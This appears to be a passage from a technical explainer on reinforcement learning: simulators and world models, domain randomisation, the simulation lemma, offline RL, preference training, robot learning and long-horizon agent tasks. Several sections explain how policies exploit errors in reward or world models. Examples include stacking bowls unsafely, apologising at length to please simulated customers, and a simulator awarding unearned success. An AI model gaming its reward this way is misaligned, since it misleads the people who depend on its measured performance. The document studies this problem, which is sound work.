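A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program makes about 20,000 decisions in that time. The game software reports who won, but that single result gives little guidance about individual decisions. The researchers therefore used their knowledge of the game to write a more detailed reward at the start of the project. It gave 5 points for winning, 2.25 for destroying an outer tower, and small amounts for gold and experience, and it deducted 1 for the death of a hero. In a smaller experiment that rewarded only the final result, the program learned much more slowly but still learned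 to beat a hand-written opponent consistently.

If a person had supplied all the rewards by watching all of this play at normal speed, it would have taken about 394 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 197,000 people. Just noting the winner of each of the roughly 526 million games, at five seconds per game, would still have taken one person about 365 working years.

A reward model could have cut the human work much further, but ten months of training would have given OpenAI Five many chances to exploit the model's errors. The game's fixed rules defined winning reliably, and most tasks outside games lack such a reliable definition of success.

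### Domain randomisation and the reality gap

Simulators copy the real world imperfectly, and researchers call the difference the *reality gap*. Suppose the friction coefficient between a plate and a real table is 0.45, but the simulator uses 0.30. A robot that practises in the simulator will learn to push too gently for the real table, and the plate will stop short of its target.

*Domain randomisation* changes the simulator's settings at random from one episode to the next. If ξ stands for the settings and p(ξ) for the range that the designers chose, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

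average, over settings ξ drawn from p(ξ), of the expected return in a simulator with those settings

If friction varies between 0.2 and 0.6, one fixed push will often fail. The robot does better if it watches the plate and keeps pushing until the plate arrives. It can then handle the real table without anyone measuring its friction, as long as the real value lies within that range.

Berner and colleagues randomised the heroes in each training game and the items they bought, to prepare the program for opponents with unfamiliar strategies. OpenAI also reports that a policy trained entirely in simulation could turn a block with a physical robot hand.

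Randomisation depends on people choosing the right properties to vary and the right ranges for them. If ten properties matter and each range has an independent 95% chance of including the real value, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Randomisation also does not account for effects that the simulator leaves out.

Wider variation can also take longer to master. OpenAI saw very little slowdown when it increased the number of heroes from 5 to 18. With up to 25 heroes, the program was still improving after several weeks, but too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match. It competed with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

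### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* limits how far errors in a model can distort its estimate of a policy's return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh, who proved it in 2002. An error in the predicted reward counts once for each step. Errors in the predicted next state can do more damage because every later prediction starts from the wrong state, and this possible damage grows with the square of the number of steps that matter.

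Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it as follows for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's true value and V̂ is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for any step. ε_T is the largest total difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state, so half of it is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The discount factor γ determines the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent considers.

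With γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps and the highest possible return is 1,000. The limits are then:

| Error in the model | Limit from the original lemma | Limit from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards wrong by up to 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Up to 0.1% of the next-state probability in the wrong place | 999 | 500 |

The original limit on the error caused by wrong next-state predictions is almost as large as the entire return, so it is of little use to the designer. It is loose because it adds another 0.1% of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted futures overlap, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. They also construct a pair of environments that reaches their limit, which shows that it cannot be improved.

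A simple case shows why long episodes are difficult. If a model errs independently in 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Length of the episode | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10% |
| 1,000 steps | 63% |
| 1,900 steps, about the length of a table clearing | 85% |
| 20,000 steps, about the length of a Dota game | Almost 100% |

To have a 90% chance of completing 20,000 steps without an error, the model could make only about one error every 190,000 steps. Many errors are harmless, such as a cup that changes colour. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely because a wrong prediction becomes part of the input for the next one.

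### How errors attract the policy

The simulation lemma compares how one fixed policy performs in the model and in reality. But training selects the policy with the highest return in the model, which may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the selected policy's. Lobel and Parr show that the possible loss is therefore twice the limit for a fixed policy. In the example with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, that loss is about 1,000, the entire return, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

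As with reward models, training favours errors that make a policy look good. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 plans that are all worth 50 in reality, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. The agent will pick the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 62.5 on average, but it will still get only 50.

The agent loses nothing in this case, because the plans are equally good. But suppose the model wrongly predicts that tall stacks of bowls never fall. A robot that practises in this model may learn to put every bowl on one stack, since that saves time, and the stack will fall over in a real kitchen. A perfect reward would not prevent this, because it would correctly favour a stable stack, and the model would wrongly predict that the robot had made one.

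Another version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the model's average error on recorded data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the recordings. The extra term matters because a model that is accurate on the recorded data can still be wrong about behaviour that the recordings don't include. Designers can respond by collecting new recordings or by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

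### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. A player has to gather wood and stone, make progressively better tools, and find a diamond deep underground. This takes experienced people about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

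The researchers used 2,541 hours of recordings in which paid players' actions accompany the video. Training had three phases:

1. One network learned to compress each video frame. Another learned to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers added outputs that predict the player's next action and the reward for each of 20 tasks. This produced a policy that imitates people and a reward model.
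3. The policy practised inside the world model. Each practice run started from a moment in the recordings, and the reward model scored what followed.

Each predicted sequence starts from a recorded moment and covers only part of a game, so errors have less time to build up than they would over a whole game. A value estimate accounts for the rewards that would come after the sequence ends.

The design also guards against an overly favourable world model. The policy learned to imitate the stretches of play in which people completed a task, but the world model learned from an even sample of all the play. Otherwise it might have predicted success too often. The world model also receives no information about the agent's task, so a diamond can't appear merely because the agent is looking for one. Finally, a penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates people.

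In testing, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent that started from the pretrained model Gemma 3 and learned only by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, but it did so in just 0.7% of episodes, or only about one in 40 of those in which it had an iron pickaxe.

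#### What the world model gets wrong

In another test, a person played inside several world models using a mouse and keyboard. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in Dreamer 4's model, but only 5 in the best earlier model. That earlier model tended to add large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks.

Dreamer 4's model has a memory of 9.6 seconds, so it can lose track of places the player has left. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change or become unclear. These errors matter in a task where the player must collect materials over many minutes.

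#### The human contribution

Dreamer 4 practiced without human feedback, but it relied on 2,541 hours of gameplay that people had recorded beforehand. The recordings included a log of events in the game, which the researchers turned into rewards. A video of someone clearing a table has no such log, so a person would have to mark when each stage was complete.

An earlier version of Dreamer needed no human play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained on Minecraft discovered diamonds within 100 million steps. Those agents practised in the real game, with simplified crafting commands. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of human play instead, which makes sense for a robot that could hurt someone while practising but not for a game that costs little to run.

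World models may eventually need fewer specially made recordings, because they could learn much of what they need from ordinary videos, which do not record anyone's key presses. Hafner and colleagues gave one model all 2,541 hours of video but the players' actions for only 100 of them. The model achieved 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit on another.

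### DreamGym: a language model as the environment

DreamGym, the system by Chen and colleagues, trains agents that use websites and carry out household tasks described in text. A language model plays the environment, which the researchers call an experience model. After each action by the agent, it does the following:

1. It reads the task, the history of the episode and some similar recorded experiences.
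2. It writes out its reasoning about what the action would cause.
3. It describes the next state, such as a list of products on a shopping page.
4. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent has just completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

The experience model also takes tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and writes harder variations of them. The researchers trained the model on 3,600 to 5,200 recorded trajectories per environment, in which another language model had explained why each action led to the next state.

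The following success rates are for an agent based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained using GRPO:

| Where the agent practised | Real steps | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the original environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

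Simulated practice alone worked almost as well as real practice on shopping and somewhat worse on household tasks. Adding a short period of real practice gave the best results for this agent. Across all the agents and learning algorithms tested on these two environments, the combination beat real practice alone in 9 of 12 comparisons and was slightly worse in the other 3.

The paper's text mentions WebArena success rates above 30%, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym. The test has 165 tasks, so the rise from 6.1% to 9.1% means only 15 successes instead of 10. Technical problems also hampered practice in the real environment, which could run only four sessions at a time and scored some outcomes incorrectly.

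The zero in the table counts only the agent's own practice. The 4,800 WebArena recordings, at about ten steps each, contain roughly 48,000 real steps. Many came from the most successful agents on a public leaderboard, so agents that could do some of the tasks already existed.

In experiments that removed one component at a time, taking out the model's reasoning lowered success from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. Without the history of the episode, the simulated environment became less consistent. Agents trained on one kind of website did fairly well on the other, but their performance dropped sharply on household tasks.

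Chen and colleagues argue that the simulation does not have to be realistic in every detail, as long as its rewards and the consequences of actions are right. They support this with a version of the simulation lemma, which says that an agent improves in reality if its gain in the simulation exceeds a penalty for the model's errors. But the penalty depends on the largest error for any state and action. They had GPT-4o rate 100 trajectories on criteria such as consistency and factual accuracy, and these ratings can't rule out a large error elsewhere.

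DreamGym also uses the same language model to simulate the environment and judge the agent's success. If the model incorrectly predicts that the agent has bought the right product, it may describe a successful purchase and also award the point. A separate check on the real site could catch this error, but purely simulated practice has no such check.

### When the environment is made of people

In negotiation or customer service, much of the environment is another person. A *simulated user* is a program that takes that person's place, such as a language model prompted to act as a customer with a late parcel. It can talk to an agent thousands of times, but real customers may respond differently.

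OpenAI Five provides some evidence about practising with substitutes for people. It trained only with and against copies of itself. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Still, 29 teams beat it, some more than once. It could also play alongside human teammates, which surprised OpenAI.

Dota suits this kind of practice because the rules decide who wins, regardless of the players' opinions. One team's gain is also the other's loss, and Berner and colleagues designed the rewards to reflect this, so two copies can't both earn more by cooperating. In a negotiation, both sides can gain, so two copies trained together might settle on unusual signals or concessions that a human negotiator would not understand or accept.

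Customer service is harder to simulate, because the customer supplies both the next reply and much of the judgement. A program can check whether the agent issued the correct refund, but not whether the customer found the explanation helpful. Suppose an agent has two ways to respond to a complaint:

| Response | Real customers satisfied | Simulated customers satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80% | 75% |
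| Apologise at length | 30% | 85% |

The simulation is almost right about the effect of solving a customer's problem, but training would still teach the agent to apologise at length. Recordings of past conversations may not correct the error, because they show how customers responded to human staff, who perhaps never apologised this way. Varying the simulated customers' moods and problems would help only if some of them disliked long apologies.

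The simulated person in Asghari and colleagues' study has a similar limitation. DreamGym's results do not show how well simulated users work, because none of its three test environments includes a user who responds.

Its mix of simulated practice and a little real practice suggests a cautious approach to customer service. A company could train an agent on simulated users, then compare their satisfaction with that of real customers. With 400 real conversations, the measured satisfaction rate would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison would easily reveal the 55-point error about apologies. The company would have to repeat the comparison as the agent changed.

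## Learning from recorded data

An agent can also learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without acting in a simulation or the real world. This is called *offline reinforcement learning*, or sometimes batch reinforcement learning. The algorithm uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to look for a policy that would get more reward than the recorded behaviour did. The agent can't break anything while it learns, but it has no way to test actions that the recordings don't cover.

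Several other methods use recordings in a similar way:

| Method | What it learns from | How it tells good from bad | New trials during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, or behavioural cloning | Demonstrations | It doesn't, and copies every action | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Any recordings, good or bad | Rewards | No |
| Off-policy learning with new data | Old recordings and the agent's latest attempts | Rewards | Yes |
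| Training on fixed preferences | Pairs of clips or answers | People's choices between them | No |

Suppose a robot empties a bowl neatly but then drops it in one recording, and spills the leftovers but stacks the bowl well in another. Imitation would copy the mistakes too. Offline reinforcement learning can take the emptying from the first recording and the stacking from the second, as long as the two pass through similar states in between. PEBBLE and HIL-SERL also reuse old recordings, but they keep adding new ones, so they are off-policy rather than offline. Dreamer 4 practised inside a world model and never played the real game during training.

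### How copying errors add up

Imitation is the simplest way to use recordings, but it can fail on long tasks even if the copy is nearly perfect. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visited, and every wrong step costs 1. A mistake may take the robot to a state that no demonstration covers, and from there it may go wrong at every remaining step. In an episode of T steps, the robot has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can cost up to T. The limit on the extra cost is therefore

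ε × T × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the limit is 1,000, the total if the robot got every step wrong, so the formula guarantees nothing in this case. In the true worst case, the robot could never recover from its first mistake and would spend about 368 steps off course on average. Real robots can recover from many mistakes, such as putting a bowl down slightly too far to the left.

The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

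1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

The policy learns what to do after its own mistakes, because the expert labels the states those mistakes lead to. This lowers the limit to about u × ε × T, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the limit in the example is 1 instead of 1,000. If a wrong action can smash a glass or jam the gripper for the rest of the episode, u is large and DAgger's guarantee is much weaker.

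DAgger also requires an expert to return after every round to label the states the policy visited, though the expert can work from recordings. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps contain 10,000 states, which would take more than five and a half hours to label at two seconds each. The right arm movement is also hard to specify from a still image. A later variant, human-gated DAgger, depends on live feedback because a person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong.

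### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

Rewards can show an agent which recorded actions to avoid, but a standard algorithm can still be misled by actions that nobody recorded. *Q-learning* estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It updates its estimate using the reward r and the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

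Suppose the robot has picked up a bowl and can either carry it to the stack or throw it there. The recordings include 100 carries and no throws, but the neural network produces an estimate for both:

| Action | Times recorded | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Throw | 0 | −10 | 9 |

The policy will throw the bowl. The error also spreads to earlier steps. If γ is 1 and picking up the bowl earns no reward, Q-learning will assign that action a value of 9 instead of 6.

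If the agent could practise, it would throw a bowl, see it break and lower its estimate of 9. Nothing in a fixed dataset corrects that estimate, so longer training doesn't help. A real robot arm has a vast number of possible movements, so the network will probably overrate at least one of them.

Most offline algorithms prevent this through *pessimism*, which means avoiding actions, or giving them low estimates, when the data contain little information about their results.

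#### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning in 2020. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

α × [log(sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The logarithm is close to the highest estimate for any action, so the penalty is large when an unrecorded action looks much better than the recorded one. For the bowl, it is

log(e⁶ + e⁹) − 6 ≈ 3.05

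multiplied by α. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the estimate for throwing. Once that estimate has fallen to 3, the bracket is only about 0.05, and the policy carries the bowl. The ordinary part of the loss keeps the estimate for carrying close to 6.

The designer has to choose α. If it is too small, throwing may still look best. If it is too large, the algorithm also undervalues good actions that are rare in the data, and the policy becomes little better than a copy of the recorded behavior.

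#### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, learns a value V for each state by averaging over the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. It never estimates the value of an unrecorded action during training.

Suppose the robot carries the bowl in half of the recordings, for a return of 6, and drags it in the other half, for a return of 2. The ordinary average is 4. If the algorithm gives a weight of 0.9 to returns above its estimate and 0.1 to returns below it, the estimate settles where

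0.9 × (6 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 2)

This gives V = 5.6, which is close to the return of the best recorded action. The algorithm then uses V instead of the highest Q in the update, so it never uses the imaginary value of 9 for throwing.

Implicit Q-learning produces a policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. Carrying has an advantage of 6 − 5.6 = 0.4, and dragging has an advantage of 2 − 5.6 = −3.6. If the weight is the exponential of the advantage, carrying counts about 55 times as much as dragging. The policy can combine the best parts of many recordings, but this training does not teach it to choose movements unlike any in the data, even if they would work better.

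### Adding rewards to old recordings

These algorithms need rewards, but a recording of a robot usually contains only images and movements. People can judge a small share of the recordings, and a reward model can then score the rest.

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) applied reinforcement learning to more than 400 hours of recordings from robot arms. They kept everything, including demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies, and episodes in which a script moved the gripper to random places.

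In *reward sketching*, a person moves through a video of a robot and draws a curve showing how close the robot is to completing the task. The curve enters a green zone when the robot succeeds. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. ReQueST's contractors later drew similar curves for imagined episodes.

Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but they used the scale differently. The reward model therefore learns the order of the moments rather than the exact height of the annotators' curves. If a curve is more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another, training pushes the model to predict a reward at least 0.1 higher there. The model also learns which moments count as success. It then scores every recording, including those made for other tasks.

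| Task | Episodes with sketches | Episodes in the dataset | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a green object | 894 | 37,900 | 80% |
| Stack a green object on a red one | 1,201 | 37,900 | 60% |
| Lift a cloth | 585 | 36,500 | 74% |

The first two results come from only ten starting positions each, and the third from 50 attempts. People sketched between 1.6% and 3.2% of the episodes. If each episode took one minute to sketch, the 1,201 sketches for stacking would take about 20 hours, and sketching the whole dataset would take about 630 hours.

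The policy needed recordings from other tasks to learn to lift. When the researchers kept the same reward model but trained the policy only on lifting episodes, it never lifted the object in tests. Even the random movements helped, as success at lifting unfamiliar objects fell from 50% to 20% without them.

Early reward models sometimes gave high scores to unwanted behaviour, and the policies exploited these errors. People then sketched rewards for some of these episodes, and the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy. They usually repeated this two or three times per task. Each round of training was offline, but the researchers had to run the policy on a real robot to discover its mistakes.

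Sketching works when people can see progress towards a goal, as in stacking. It is harder to apply to walking, which repeats the same movements, or to tasks in which speed matters.

#### How few annotations are enough

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, tried to reduce the labelling further. They used a simulated arm, four tasks and about 8,000 recorded episodes per task, and compared two kinds of annotation:

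- *Step labels* mark exactly when the arm has completed the task. The researchers used them for 16 to 47 successful episodes per task.
- *Episode labels* say only that the arm succeeded at some point. The researchers used them for 181 to 371 episodes per task.

In both cases, the reward model at first treated every unlabelled episode as a failure from start to finish. Some of those episodes were successful, so some of the training labels were wrong.

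With episode labels, the model also had to infer when success occurred. The researchers first assumed that every labelled episode became successful after the same number of steps. They then split the recordings in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model relabel the other half. They repeated this several times. Because neither model labelled its own training data, each was less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

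The best methods, both with and without step labels, performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward, while imitation reached only a third to two-thirds of that policy's score. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but can make up for the shortage when there are only 20 to 50.

The annotations came from the simulator's true reward, so they contained no human errors. The researchers also labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between versions of the reward model. If those are included, the method with step labels needed about 95 to 117 labelled episodes per task instead of 16 to 47.

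The choice of learning algorithm mattered too. The main algorithm, which imitated recorded actions and gave more weight to those with better estimated results, worked well with the learned rewards. A second algorithm, similar to the one Cabi and colleagues used, failed completely with a learned reward model, although it did reasonably well on two of the tasks with true rewards. The researchers suggest that staying close to the recorded actions made the first algorithm less sensitive to errors in the reward.

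### Good results from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that some offline algorithms can do well even when the rewards contain no useful information. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms.

One task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. Policies trained on wrong rewards often did better than both imitation and the policies that had produced the recordings. Some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

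Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm avoids actions that might lead outside the recorded situations, even many steps later, a tendency they call a *survival instinct*. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings tend to show the best hopping. An agent that only tries to stay in familiar situations will therefore keep hopping.

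If the operators of a table-clearing robot stop recording whenever a plate breaks, the robot may learn to handle plates carefully without any reward for doing so. But if the recordings cover only slow and timid clearing, a robot trained with a pessimistic algorithm will clear tables slowly even if its reward favours speed.

The effect disappeared or weakened in other datasets. Every recording of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. In most of these datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the recordings came from many different policies, because agents could stay within the data in more ways, many of them poor. Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, while implicit Q-learning was more robust.

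These results help explain when varied data are useful. Cabi and colleagues needed varied recordings, but they also had a reward model that could distinguish good behaviour from bad. If the reward signal is poor, a narrow set of good recordings may be safer.

#### What this means for benchmarks

A high score on an offline benchmark does not prove that an algorithm has learned from the reward. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well. They measure how much help the dataset gives by

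best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return with wrong rewards)

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the agents with wrong rewards earns 80, the result is 100/20 = 5. If that agent earns nothing, the result is 1.

Konyushkova and colleagues trained reward models on a few annotations, and the resulting agents outperformed imitation learning. But an offline algorithm can sometimes do that even when every reward is zero, so comparing their agents with one trained on zero rewards would show more clearly how much the annotations contributed.

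### Fixed preferences for language models

Language models can also learn from judgements that people made in advance. In its basic form, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answers that people have already compared, and the model generates no new answers during training.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change relative to each other, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose the frozen copy of the starting model gives each answer a probability of 10%. After training, the preferred answer has a probability of 8% and the rejected one 2%. With β = 1, the predicted chance that people choose the preferred answer is

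(8/10) / (8/10 + 2/10) = 0.8

It was 0.5 before training, so the loss has fallen. But 10 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, which nobody compared. We can't tell from the fixed pairs whether those answers are good, just as we can't tell from recordings of carried bowls what happens when a robot throws one.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Tang and colleagues compared training on fixed pairs of answers with online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers to be judged. The online methods did clearly better. Neither the quality nor the coverage of the fixed data was enough to explain the gap, and using larger models did not remove it. The gap also appeared with loss functions that don't compare pairs.

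Models trained offline were better than those trained online at recognising which of two answers was better, but they wrote worse answers. A model's accuracy at ranking recorded pairs may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will write.

Online training also did better in the 2026 comparison by Asghari and colleagues, but their best method combined it with choosing pairs by disagreement, so the whole gain can't be attributed to fresh answers.

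### Robots that learn from their own recordings

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence released π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call the training method RECAP. After a first stage on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and further demonstrations of the chosen task, it repeats three steps:

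1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns from all the recordings to predict how many steps remain until success. Failures get a very low value.
3. The system uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. It marks the action "positive" or "negative", and the policy learns to produce the recorded actions with these marks as part of its input.

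When the robot works on its own, the system gives it the mark "positive" to get the better kind of action. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts without treating them as good behaviour. It also imitates only recorded actions, which avoids the problem of the thrown bowl.

The value predictions help locate the cause of a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't fit the portafilter (the handled coffee holder) into an espresso machine because it gripped the portafilter at the wrong angle much earlier.

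RECAP marks every human correction as positive. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming experts always make good corrections, though they admit that quality varies in practice. The pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues gives reason to doubt the assumption, although trained operators may do better than its participants.

#### How much the new attempts helped

The researchers tested the method on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. They compared the final model with one trained only on recorded demonstrations. Also training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on all tasks except varied laundry.

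The amount of new data varied by task:

| Task | New attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 without corrections | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Twice as many successes per hour |

The box-assembly robot got slower after the first round and improved only after the second. An attempt could take up to ten minutes and still count as a success. If every attempt took that long, an operator would spend 60 hours supervising the 360 attempts in each round. People also had to reset the scene and label the outcomes.

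RECAP trains offline within each round, since it collects a batch of recordings before updating the policy. A later method from the same company, RL Token, updates a small network while the robot practises and leaves the large model unchanged. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *RL Token* that this raised success at inserting a screw from 20% to 65%, with at most a few hours of practice. A person still labelled the outcome of every episode.

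#### One model from many specialists

For π∗0.6, the researchers trained a separate specialist for each task. Its successor, π0.7, released in April 2026, learns from recordings of the specialists' attempts during reinforcement learning, as well as from demonstrations, failures and human videos (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

Each robot recording can come with labels that describe how well the robot did, including the episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and marks on segments that contain a mistake. People supplied the scores and marks. The model learns by imitation, but these labels let it distinguish careful work from poor work. At test time, the researchers request a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fastest 15% of recordings.

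The single model performed about as well as the π∗0.6 specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes, and completed varied laundry and box building faster. Ai and colleagues also trained one version without the recordings of robots working on their own and another without the quality information. Both did worse on every task in this comparison, mainly because they succeeded less often per hour. The company ran these tests itself, but they suggest that a new model can learn from old attempts without anyone repeating them, provided that people have recorded how good those attempts were.

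## Episodes too long for anyone to watch

A robot can clear a table in a minute and a half, so a person can watch the whole attempt, but an agent that repairs a large computer program may take thousands of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. A person may not have time to check even one such episode, and the agent gets very few results to learn from relative to the computing it uses.

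### How long the tasks have become

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The reference times come from professionals who are new to the project, so someone who already knows it might need less time.

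In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything longer. Its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

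Doubling the horizon takes more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

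Reading the record of an episode can take longer than doing the task. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, and o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half. The philosopher Toby Ord guesses that o3 needed to write about a million of those tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read them, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Reading 16 attempts at one task would take 800 hours. A reviewer who skips most of the text may miss the step that mattered.

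### One bit per episode

Ord's essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that long episodes also give the model very little to learn from. If an episode ends in a pass or a fail, the result carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. With a chance of success p, the average is

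−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A result that the model could have predicted carries less information:

| Chance of success | Bits per episode | Chance that 16 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% |

In the last row, a system that compares 16 attempts per task would go through about 63 tasks, or 1,000 episodes, before its first success. At a million tokens per episode, that would be a billion tokens.

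Ord estimates that a language model learning to predict text gets up to 16 bits of information per token at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it. A pass-or-fail task that takes a million tokens gives less than a millionth of a bit per token, so reinforcement learning on such tasks provides something like a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

In METR's data, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A method that learns by comparing attempts at the same task would learn only from the tasks with mixed results.

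#### What the argument leaves out

Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may not use all the information in its training text either. Information also varies in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. Scores for partial success could convey more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits.

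DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME contest rose about fivefold during training. If the only feedback was a pass or fail on each of its 5.3 million answers, that feedback contained at most 660 kilobytes of information. So little information may be enough because this kind of training seems mostly to change how often a model uses methods it already has, and picking one method out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits.

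Ord explains such successes by arguing that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills. He expects the low information rate to result in less improvement on subjects outside the training tasks.

The calculation also counts only the final result. An agent that runs a program sees error messages, test results and the contents of files, all of which are evidence of how its environment behaves. An algorithm that learns from these observations can get much more than one bit from a failed episode.

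### Why length need not be the obstacle

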